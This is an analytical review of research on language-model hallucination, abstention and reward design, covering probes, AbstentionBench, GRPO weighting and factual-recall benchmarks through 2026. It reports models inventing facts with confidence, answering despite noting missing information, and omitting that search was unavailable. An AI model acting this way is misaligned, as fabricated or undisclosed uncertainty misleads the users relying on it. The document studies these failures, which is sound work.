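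Most of these are not the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted. If the accepted openings have a probability of at least 0.2, a wrong first token can have a probability of at most 0.8. A three-token answer starting with that token then has a geometric mean probability of at most 0.93, below Huang's threshold of 0.95. Only a longer answer, or one that goes wrong after an acceptable first token, could count in both studies.

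When the model in Huang's study was confidently wrong, it usually assigned very little probability to the right answer. The right answer's first token was among the model's five most likely tokens for about half of these errors on TriviaQA, but only for 21% to 28% on PopQA, which has more questions about little-known subjects. The model may therefore have come close to the right answer in many of its confident errors on common facts, while those on obscure facts may more often come from missing knowledge.

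Models can make confident errors on facts they know even without post-training. Simhi and colleagues found such errors in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, at rates of 9% to 43%. These rates can't be compared directly with Huang's counts because they are based on a different definition of certainty.

### Whether post-training makes errors harder to detect

Huang and colleagues report that errors become harder to detect after post-training, while Yeom and colleagues report that chat models contain more information about correctness than base models do. The two studies used different signals, as the AUROC figures below show.

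| Signal | Questions | Base models | Chat models | Works without the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of repeated answers (Huang) | Open, selection unclear | 0.78 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Probability of the generated answer (Yeom) | Open | 0.75–0.81 | 0.71–0.78 | Yes |
| Probe on activations before the answer (Yeom) | Multiple choice | Llama 0.50–0.63, Qwen 0.60–0.84 | 0.61–0.87 | Yes, after training on labelled answers |
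| Probability of the correct option (Yeom) | Multiple choice | 0.56–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | No |

The second row covers all four Llama sizes and Qwen2.5 72B. In each of these five pairs, the chat model's own token probability separated right from wrong answers less well than the base model's, by up to 0.07. Yeom's results therefore agree with Huang's about the direction of the change in the model's output. (The smaller Qwen base models can't be compared in this way, because they usually began with a blank line and got no more than 3% of the questions right.)

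The near-perfect scores in the last row come from a measure that needs the answer key. If a chat model gives option B a probability of 0.99 when the right answer is C, then C has a probability of at most 0.01, so the measure can be used to detect the error. A user without the answer key can't use this measure and sees only that the model is 99% sure of B.

Overconfidence improves the score. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the correct option has a probability near 1 if the model is right and near 0 if it is wrong. A base model that spreads its probability more evenly might give the correct option 0.35 whether it is right or wrong. So the rise to 0.97 or more mainly shows that chat models put nearly all their probability on one option, not that their mistakes are easier to catch.

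The probes can be used as detectors because they need labelled answers only for training, not for new questions. Yeom and colleagues trained them on activations recorded before the model had written anything. At the best reported layer for each Qwen model, the probe scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher on the chat version than on the base version. At the last layer, the 9-billion-parameter base model scored slightly higher than its chat version (0.844 against 0.835), although Yeom and colleagues state that the chat version did better at every size. All of these probes used multiple-choice questions, so the chat models' advantage may partly reflect their greater familiarity with that format.

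Huang and colleagues tested probes on open questions, using 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors. With late-layer activations from Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.81 before ten passes of DPO and 0.80 afterward. Huang and colleagues call the earlier model "base", but the pretrained Mistral made only 97 confident errors in their main comparison, and elsewhere they use the same label for the chat model before the extra DPO. The result therefore shows that further preference tuning barely changed the signal, but not that the signal survived all of post-training.

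When Mistral's chat version answered confidently, agreement between repeated answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The answer's probability reached 0.66. A developer with access to the model's activations and a few thousand labelled answers could probably catch confident errors that checking for agreement misses.

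## Abstention after preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues asked the Tülu 3 checkpoints only for names, so their counts of confident errors don't measure how each stage affects a model's readiness to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same checkpoints on questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones for comparison.

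### Six kinds of question

| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has chosen the host |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it |
| Stale | What is the audience score of a series' newest season? | The score may have changed since training |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | People disagree |
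| Underspecified context | A counsellor advises Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | The text doesn't mention their plans |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | The user didn't name a team |

The chat version of OLMo 7B failed on several of these. It answered that Orwell finished *Tom Sawyer* in 1939 and published it in June 1938. To show that Betty was the future scientist, it quoted a sentence about her plans that doesn't appear in the prompt.

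Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets themselves by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. One resulting question is just "How many bolts in total does it take?"

None of the six kinds covers a fact the model simply doesn't know, such as the birthplace of Ilse Varnholt, a real but obscure botanist. A model could learn to ask for clarification, such as which team the user means, and still invent a birthplace for her.

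The main score is recall, which measures how often the model abstains on questions that call for it. A second model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. Abstention is defined broadly and includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and giving several points of view.

The judge matched human labels on 88% of a test sample and identified 83% of the real abstentions. Its instructions include the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Seeing this label could bias the judge's decisions on borderline replies.

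### Abstention at each Tülu 3 stage

The table gives average recall over all the datasets, and accuracy on the questions that do have answers.

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

DPO raised recall by 0.10 at both sizes. Kirichenko and colleagues report that SFT and DPO both helped on most kinds of question, but that SFT sharply reduced abstention when the context lacked a detail. Twelve of the 20 datasets test missing context, which probably explains why the smaller model's average didn't rise after SFT.

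The SFT data may have contained few prompts with missing details. This would fit the account by Kang and colleagues, in which a model copies the default response from its training examples. If every word problem in the training data comes with a solution, the model learns to always give one.

RLVR lowered recall by 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. Kirichenko and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that a clear-cut reward for right answers makes models worse at handling uncertain questions. The drop is very small given that the judge mislabels 12% of replies, but it is more believable because it appears at both sizes and because Huang and colleagues found that confident errors also increased at this stage.

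The base models' scores should also be read with some caution, because the models were prompted without a chat format and the judge may count a long, wandering continuation as an abstention if it contains enough doubt. Tülu 3's post-training data also include the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the datasets in the benchmark, so some of the later gains may come from training on similar questions.

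Meta's own post-training of the same base models, which used several rounds of SFT and DPO, raised recall from 0.44 to 0.66 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.49 to 0.64 at 70 billion. The smaller model gained three times as much recall from Meta's recipe as from Tülu 3's. Recall varied little with size among Meta's chat models, and the 405-billion-parameter version reached only 0.68.

### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

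Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the chat models from which developers had made them.

| Model | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The headline 24% drop is the average of these two differences in percentage points. It is much larger than the drop after Tülu 3's RLVR, but it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made R1 Distill by training Llama to imitate the full R1's reasoning. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and o1 scored 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69, although those two aren't a matched pair.

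The reasoning models abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects developers train them for. One problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder moves as it slides down a wall, but the text gave neither the ladder's length nor any speed. s1.1's reasoning repeatedly mentioned that the length was missing, then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres and worked backwards from the four options. Its final answer was 6√2, with no caveat. For the question about bolts, s1.1 settled on the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

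When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstentions overall, but also more abstentions on questions the model should have answered. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore a weak signal by itself. Models like s1.1, whose training encourages them to stop and reconsider, express doubt about problems they can solve.

Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention. As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed level or fell, depending on the dataset. o1's abstention showed no steady trend as reasoning effort increased. On the science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

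The test itself may have discouraged s1.1 from abstaining. After the model finished reasoning, the researchers appended "Final Answer:" and had it continue from there. A number or an option letter is a much more natural continuation than a request for the ladder's length. A fair test would let both versions of the model finish their responses without this prompt.

A system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, recovered some of the lost abstention. The researchers used it to instruct the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or made a false assumption. Recall rose for ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant increase in needless abstentions. But the prompt describes most of the situations in the benchmark, so it may help less in situations it doesn't mention.

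### DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and their predecessors

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compares models with and without large-scale reasoning training on three hallucination tests, where higher scores are better. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and HalluQA is a similar test built for Chinese models. In both, another model judges whether the answer is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses the correct answer to a question from two options.

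| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 23.2 | 29.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

R1 scored 8 to 19 points lower than V3. QwQ-32B also hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its counterpart without reasoning training, and scored lower than even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so learning to reason doesn't always cause this decline.

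The HaluEval-QA scores also give reason to doubt the measurement. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, but QwQ got 29.6%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning got 11.6%. Not knowing the answers can't explain scores that far below chance. Either the models systematically preferred the false answer, or many of their replies contained no verdict that could be scored, for instance because the reasoning ran too long. None of the three scores counts abstentions separately, so a change in any of them could come from more false answers or fewer refusals.

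Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. They give three theoretical reasons why a right-or-wrong reward could cause such errors.

The first is noise. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the variance of the training signal is proportional to p(1 − p). This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, although Li and Ng call the variance extremely high when p is small. Only the variance relative to the squared average signal grows, as (1 − p)/p, from 1 to 99 over the same range. Training on rare successes is therefore erratic, but erratic updates don't obviously favour false facts.

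Li and Ng also argue that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rewarded answers, and that this makes it more likely to make things up. The evidence from Tülu 3 is against this, since Huang and colleagues found that the entropy of the first token fell during RLVR.

Their remaining argument concerns a model that always gives the same wrong answer. It scores zero every time, so training has no success to reinforce and nothing pushes the model toward a different answer. This explains well how a confident error can survive reinforcement learning, but not how training would create one.

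### Rewarding the false statements before a right answer

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, identify a more direct way for reinforcement learning to teach a falsehood. In their example, a model proposes that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, withdraws both claims, and then gives the correct answer, "Mount Everest". Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes the whole response more likely, including the two false claims.

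They mostly trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for reasoning models. For each question, GRPO samples several responses and gives every token in response i the same weight:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where R_i is the reward for that response. A positive A_i makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one response in eight is right, its weight is 2.65. If six of the eight are right, each of them has a weight of only 0.58. A false statement before a rare success therefore gets more than four times the push of one before an easy success.

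Atmakuru and Goyal trained six Qwen3 and OLMo models on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set came from TriviaQA and the other from QuALITY, which asks about stories and articles included in an extra round of pretraining. When a model answered correctly, GPT-4.1-mini looked for false statements in the reasoning before the answer, checking them against the original text or a web search. A manual check of 200 statements it flagged on TriviaQA confirmed that 98% were false.

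It then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question in which the falsehood was the option to look for. For Everest, this would be a question about where the mountain is, with Arizona as one of the four options. The memorization score for a falsehood h is

m(h) = average recall of h after training rewarded it − recall of h just before

Recall is 1 if a checkpoint chooses the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. If a model didn't choose Arizona before the update but did at three of the four later checkpoints, its score for that statement is 0.75. The paper averages this score over all statements and reports it in percentage points.

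| False statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a rewarded right answer | 5.66 | 4.01 | 4.83 |
| From questions not used in training | 0.47 | −0.13 | 0.17 |

The increase appeared in all six models. It was largest for questions with few correct responses, as expected from the weights above, and it persisted through a second pass over the data. PPO, the method used in Tülu 3's last training stage, gave similar results. A mild penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the QuALITY score by only about half a point.

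Retracting a false statement barely changed its score. On TriviaQA, retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. This makes sense because GRPO gives a claim and its retraction the same weight. The result may matter in practice because between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the sampled reasoning contained something false.

The effect is modest compared with the models' existing preferences. Qwen3-8B, for example, picked the false QuALITY statements 76% of the time before training rewarded that choice and 82% afterwards. The models had generated these statements themselves, so they presumably already treated them as plausible.

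### What the multiple-choice test can show

Choosing a falsehood from a list is different from stating it in an ordinary answer, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't claim otherwise. They also measured how likely the model was to generate each false statement in response to the original question. That probability jumped after the rewarded update and stayed higher, with no comparable jump for the untrained questions. This measure is closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often the model gives false answers.

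Many of the multiple-choice questions had no correct option, so even a model that knew the answer had to choose something false. Only 39 of 200 sampled TriviaQA questions included the correct answer, and none of the QuALITY questions in a similar check did. On those 39 questions, correct choices fell from 27 to 15 during training, while choices of the rewarded falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it is the best evidence that training can lead a model to choose the rewarded falsehood instead of the truth.

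Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above" so that the models could reject the other three. After training had rewarded a falsehood, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often, on average. The largest drop was in Qwen3-30B on QuALITY, from 42% to 24%. The rate did not change consistently for questions outside the training set. The researchers call the drop a fall in abstention, although rejecting three given options is a narrower skill than replying "I don't know" to an open question.

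By contrast, when a false statement had come before an incorrect final answer, training generally didn't increase recall of it, and in most cases reduced it. The models also chose "None of the above" more often, by about 8 points on average across the reported figures. Rewarding right answers therefore teaches some falsehoods and suppresses others, and the overall effect depends on the proportion of each. During the same training, accuracy on new questions rose by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA over two passes.

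This mechanism can't explain much of the change in Tülu 3, because the model's RLVR prompts were mathematics problems and instructions with a checkable format, and reasoning on such prompts contains few statements about people or places. The mechanism matters more for developers who apply reinforcement learning to factual questions.

### Evidence that post-training can reduce hallucination

In an early study, *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces hallucinations effectively, but that the effect depends on the subject. Their benchmark has 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general topics, and they studied models of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation.

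GPT-4 extracted the factual statements from each reply and judged each one as true, false or unknown. One measure is the average share of false statements in a reply, and the other is the share of replies with at least one false statement. People agreed with GPT-4's judgements in 91–95% of cases.

However, the benchmark counts a statement as a hallucination only if GPT-4 judged it false. GPT-4 relied on its own knowledge, so it might mark an invented fact about an obscure person as unknown, and the benchmark would not count it. A reply that declines to answer contains no factual statements, so declining more often would also lower the share of replies with an error. The benchmark therefore gives better evidence about errors on well-documented subjects than about what models do when they lack the answer.

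Li and Ng tried to correct the reward itself. Their method checks every sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

R = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

If a response earns a positive weight overall but contains a contradicted sentence, they also give the tokens in that sentence a negative weight. In the Everest example, training would reinforce the right answer and suppress the claim about Arizona.

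After reinforcement learning on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA, from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval-QA and from 39.5 to 52.0 on HalluQA. Its mathematics scores also improved. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model less truthful. However, this training method needs a reference text for each question, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement might suppress the trial and error that helps models solve mathematics problems.

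This reward still doesn't favour abstention. An "I don't know" with no factual claims earns 0, while a response with three supported sentences and a wrong answer in a fourth, contradicted sentence earns (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. A model could therefore earn more by surrounding a bad guess with true statements than by abstaining.

### Paying for abstention, and what it costs

A developer can reward abstention directly with the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, which deducts points for wrong answers and gives zero for "I don't know". Suppose a model responds to the question about Varnholt's birthplace eight times during training, with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention (all figures are invented). The table shows each reward minus the group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

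| Response | Right 1, wrong 0, abstain 0 | Right 1, wrong −1, abstain 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.875 | +1.625 |
| Wrong answer | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Abstention | −0.125 | +0.625 |

Training with the ordinary reward discourages the abstention exactly as much as naming the wrong town, but adding the penalty makes training reinforce the abstention. As on a benchmark, the size of the penalty sets the threshold for abstaining. With a penalty of 1, training reinforces abstention on a question when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right.

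This works only if at least one of the sampled responses is an abstention. If all eight name a town, the penalty makes wrong towns less likely, but there is no "I don't know" to reinforce. A model that learned in SFT to answer everything may therefore need some examples of abstaining before the new reward can have much effect.

A model that abstains when it is unsure also withholds some answers that would have been right. Suppose it is right 40% of the time on one set of 100 questions and 70% of the time on another. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the best policy is to decline the first set, which avoids 60 false statements but gives up 40 correct answers.

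That policy requires the model to tell the two groups apart. If it can't, all it has to go on is the overall accuracy of 55%, and it gets a higher reward by answering all 200 questions, with 90 errors. Raising the penalty to 2 moves the threshold to 67%, so the best policy is then to decline all 200, which loses 110 correct answers. A stricter reward can't replace the ability to recognise which questions are doubtful. The fine-tuned model from *Stick to What You Know* had a similar problem. It declined most unanswerable questions but also nearly half of the answerable ones.

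Benchmarks can make needless abstention look rarer than it is. Kirichenko and colleagues found that most models rarely abstained needlessly, because on most datasets nearly all of their abstentions were on questions that called for abstention. This measure, called precision, rises with the share of unanswerable questions in the test. Half of the questions in the mathematics and science datasets they built have no answer.

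Suppose a model declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 6% of answerable ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, 91% of its abstentions are correct. If only 50 of 1,000 questions from real users are unanswerable, the same model correctly declines 30 of them and wrongly declines 57 of the 950 answerable ones, so most of its abstentions are mistakes.

A reward for calibrated confidence avoids forcing a choice between answering and declining. The model gives an answer with a stated confidence q, and earns

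v − (q − v)²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and that highest average is p². An answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, but −0.27 if it states 90%.

The reward still favors answering every question, because the expected reward for an answer, p², is never below zero. The model therefore withholds no correct answers, and the user can decide how much confidence is enough. But the user has to notice the 30% next to the invented town and act on it. The reward also makes the stated confidence accurate only on questions like those in training. A model that learned to state its confidence on mathematics problems might still give an invented birthplace for Varnholt with 90% confidence.

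## Earlier and recent chat models on questions they cannot answer

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model that replaced o4-mini. On short factual questions it gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Comparing chat models over time therefore requires measuring how often each model is right, how often it is wrong and how often it abstains.

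### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

The comparison uses the SimpleQA benchmark. According to *SimpleQA*, a summary of the benchmark's design, trainers wrote the questions using the web, and two trainers had to reach the same answer to each question independently. A third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions and matched the agreed answers on 94.4% of them. About 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97%.

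Kalai and colleagues give the three rates for both models in their post for OpenAI. The last two rows below are calculated from them.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of attempted questions | 24% | 46% |
| Score if each error loses a point | −51 | −4 |

On the 4,326 questions, o4-mini made about 3,200 false statements and GPT-5-mini made about 1,100. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank o4-mini first. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of grading for models' guessing.

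If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly. Either it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, or it could answer more questions correctly than o4-mini and declined less selectively. The totals don't show which questions each model declined, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. More than half of GPT-5-mini's attempts were wrong, so it still answers too readily.

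Any response without a specific answer counts as an abstention here. A model that got stuck in a loop, as the weak base models in Ivgi's experiments did, would therefore count as abstaining.

### Accuracy from GPT-4o to GPT-5

Accuracy is the easiest figure to find for most earlier models. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, an unsigned compilation, collects the following SimpleQA results from OpenAI's publications.

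| Model | Released | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38.2% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 without thinking | August 2025 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | August 2025 | 55.0% |

The scores do not rise steadily, since GPT-4.5 outscored every model OpenAI released in the next six months. The table does not show how many of the other questions each model got wrong and how many it declined.

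The gain in accuracy from GPT-4o to o1 is easier to interpret, because *SimpleQA* also reports that the o1 models declined to answer more often. More guessing can't explain the gain, so o1 must have recalled more answers.

The same compilation lists Gemini 3 Pro at 72.1%, which would be a large jump at the end of the table, but Google DeepMind (2025) reports exactly that figure for SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark that Google derived from SimpleQA with a different selection of questions. The mix-up probably matters little here, since the *Nature* experiment found an accuracy of 0.71 for the same model on the original questions. Other models could score quite differently on the two sets.

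### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI had the new model respond to these conversations and measured how often its responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap was widest when the models had little time to reason.

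The choice of conversations favours a new model. If two models each make errors in 20% of conversations, but in different ones, they are equally reliable. But if both are tested on conversations where users flagged the older model's errors, the older model will probably repeat many of its mistakes, and the newer one will err in only about 20%, so it will look much better. How much this matters for Astra depends on how many of the flagged errors came from Sol or similar models. OpenAI warns that the error rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Neither measure counts abstentions.

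*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports results for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, on a set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. The model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer about twice as often as it said it was unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June. That could mean fewer errors, more abstentions or both.

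Google would not give a hallucination rate for its fast model of May 2026, according to the title of FeedBagel's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*. A spokesperson quoted by CCStartup said that hallucination rates "have steadily fallen as core model capabilities advance".

Developers can change their published results, so anyone who quotes a developer's figure should note the date they read it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI altered several of Astra's benchmark results within about a day of announcing the model. Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly.

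### An independent test that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual recall, in November 2025. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is the same rule as in the *Nature* experiment when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1.

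Because of this rule, subtracting a model's score from its accuracy gives its error rate. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an accuracy of 55% and a score of 33, so the model must have been wrong on 22% of the questions. The other 23% were abstentions or partly right answers. The table shows error rates calculated the same way for other models that took the first version of the test.

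| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
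| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | up to 65% | up to 21% | at least 14% | 44 |

Astra's rates are limits rather than exact figures. In September, the three highest accuracies Artificial Analysis listed were 67%, 66% and 65%. None was Astra's, so its accuracy was at most about 65%.

The table also shows why a model with high accuracy can have a mediocre score. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in the April results from Artificial Analysis, but ranked third because it answered more than a third of the questions wrong. Fable 5.1 was two points more accurate than Fable 5, but its overall score was no higher because its errors also rose by two points.

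The company replaced the first version in October. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions don't belong in one series. Most models score lower on the new version, but Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46 at the same effort setting. These were the results on 1 November 2026:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
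|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 66% | up to 18% | at least 16% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 2–4% | about half or more | 46 or less |

For the two Gemini 4 models, the calculation also uses Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that weren't fully right. The rate was 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Argon's score wasn't among the top three, so it was at most 46, which puts its accuracy below 50%.

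*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but that description fits Argon better. The article also takes a top score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, but most of Carbon's missing points come from questions it didn't answer. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

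Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 times the benefit of a right one.

The hallucination rate is also misleading on its own. On the first version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Fable 5 were both wrong on 22% of the questions, but their hallucination rates work out to 49% and 63%. Fable 5's rate is higher only because it answered more questions correctly, which leaves fewer questions in the denominator. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in August was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to know much about law or medicine, so it presumably declined almost everything.

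Some of the questions are public, so a developer could have trained on them. There is little sign of this, because across 86 models the average score on public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on private ones. Artificial Analysis lists the newer Claude models with a "fallback", which for Fable 5 is Opus 4.8, so another model may have answered some of the questions. The list will date quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* already covers a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

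### More knowledge, more abstention or a search engine

A newer model may make fewer errors because it knows more, abstains more or can search the web. Abstaining can remove wrong answers but can't add right ones, which makes some comparisons easier to interpret.

From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy hardly changed while errors fell from 40% to 22%. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined as many questions as 3.1 Pro, choosing the additional ones at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 45%. The newer model evidently declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It could instead have learned many new facts and withheld an equal number of right answers, but this is unlikely.

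Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Mythos Preview suggests that the newer model knows more. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* reports that Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and got 54.1% of those right. That is 19% of the whole set, with 16% wrong and the rest declined. Mythos Preview got 70.2% right. Opus 4 could have raised its accuracy by answering more questions, but probably not to 70%. If it had answered all of them and been right as often as on those it attempted, it would have reached 54%. Provided the two tests were run in the same way, the remaining 16 points must come from facts that Mythos Preview stored or could recall better.

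GPT-5.5 and Astra differ in how often they abstain, and perhaps also in how much they know. Astra's share of right answers was at most 8 points higher, while its share of wrong answers was at least 16 points lower. New knowledge can account for no more than half of that drop. The rest must come from more abstentions or partly right answers.

Google DeepMind reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro rarely declined to answer on AA-Omniscience, so part of the increase may come from guesses that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have withheld. Telling both models that wrong answers carry no penalty, as the *Nature* experiment did with Claude Opus 4.5, and counting their right answers again would test this cleanly.

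Search is the easiest of the three to control, because a tester can switch it off. With search, a model might find one of the few pages that mention Ilse Varnholt's birthplace and answer correctly without having learned anything about her. *SimpleQA Failure Analysis* notes that scores above 90% on other leaderboards typically depend on browsing or other tools. In its FACTS factuality tests, Google DeepMind reports results for answering with search and answering from memory separately. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on the search questions and by 35% on the memory questions.

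A model that relies on search also needs to detect when search is unavailable. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require search, disabled the tool, and counted the final messages that didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. That ratio could mean rates of 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%. The test doesn't measure whether the answers were true, but it comes closer than the flagged conversations to measuring whether a model discloses what it can't find out.

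### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

"Knowing more" covers both storing more facts and recalling them more reliably. In the Wikipedia benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, most of the strongest models' failures were failures of recall. Such failures accounted for more than 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 didn't know, and for a larger share in stronger models.

The gap between storing a fact and being able to recall it directly is largest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

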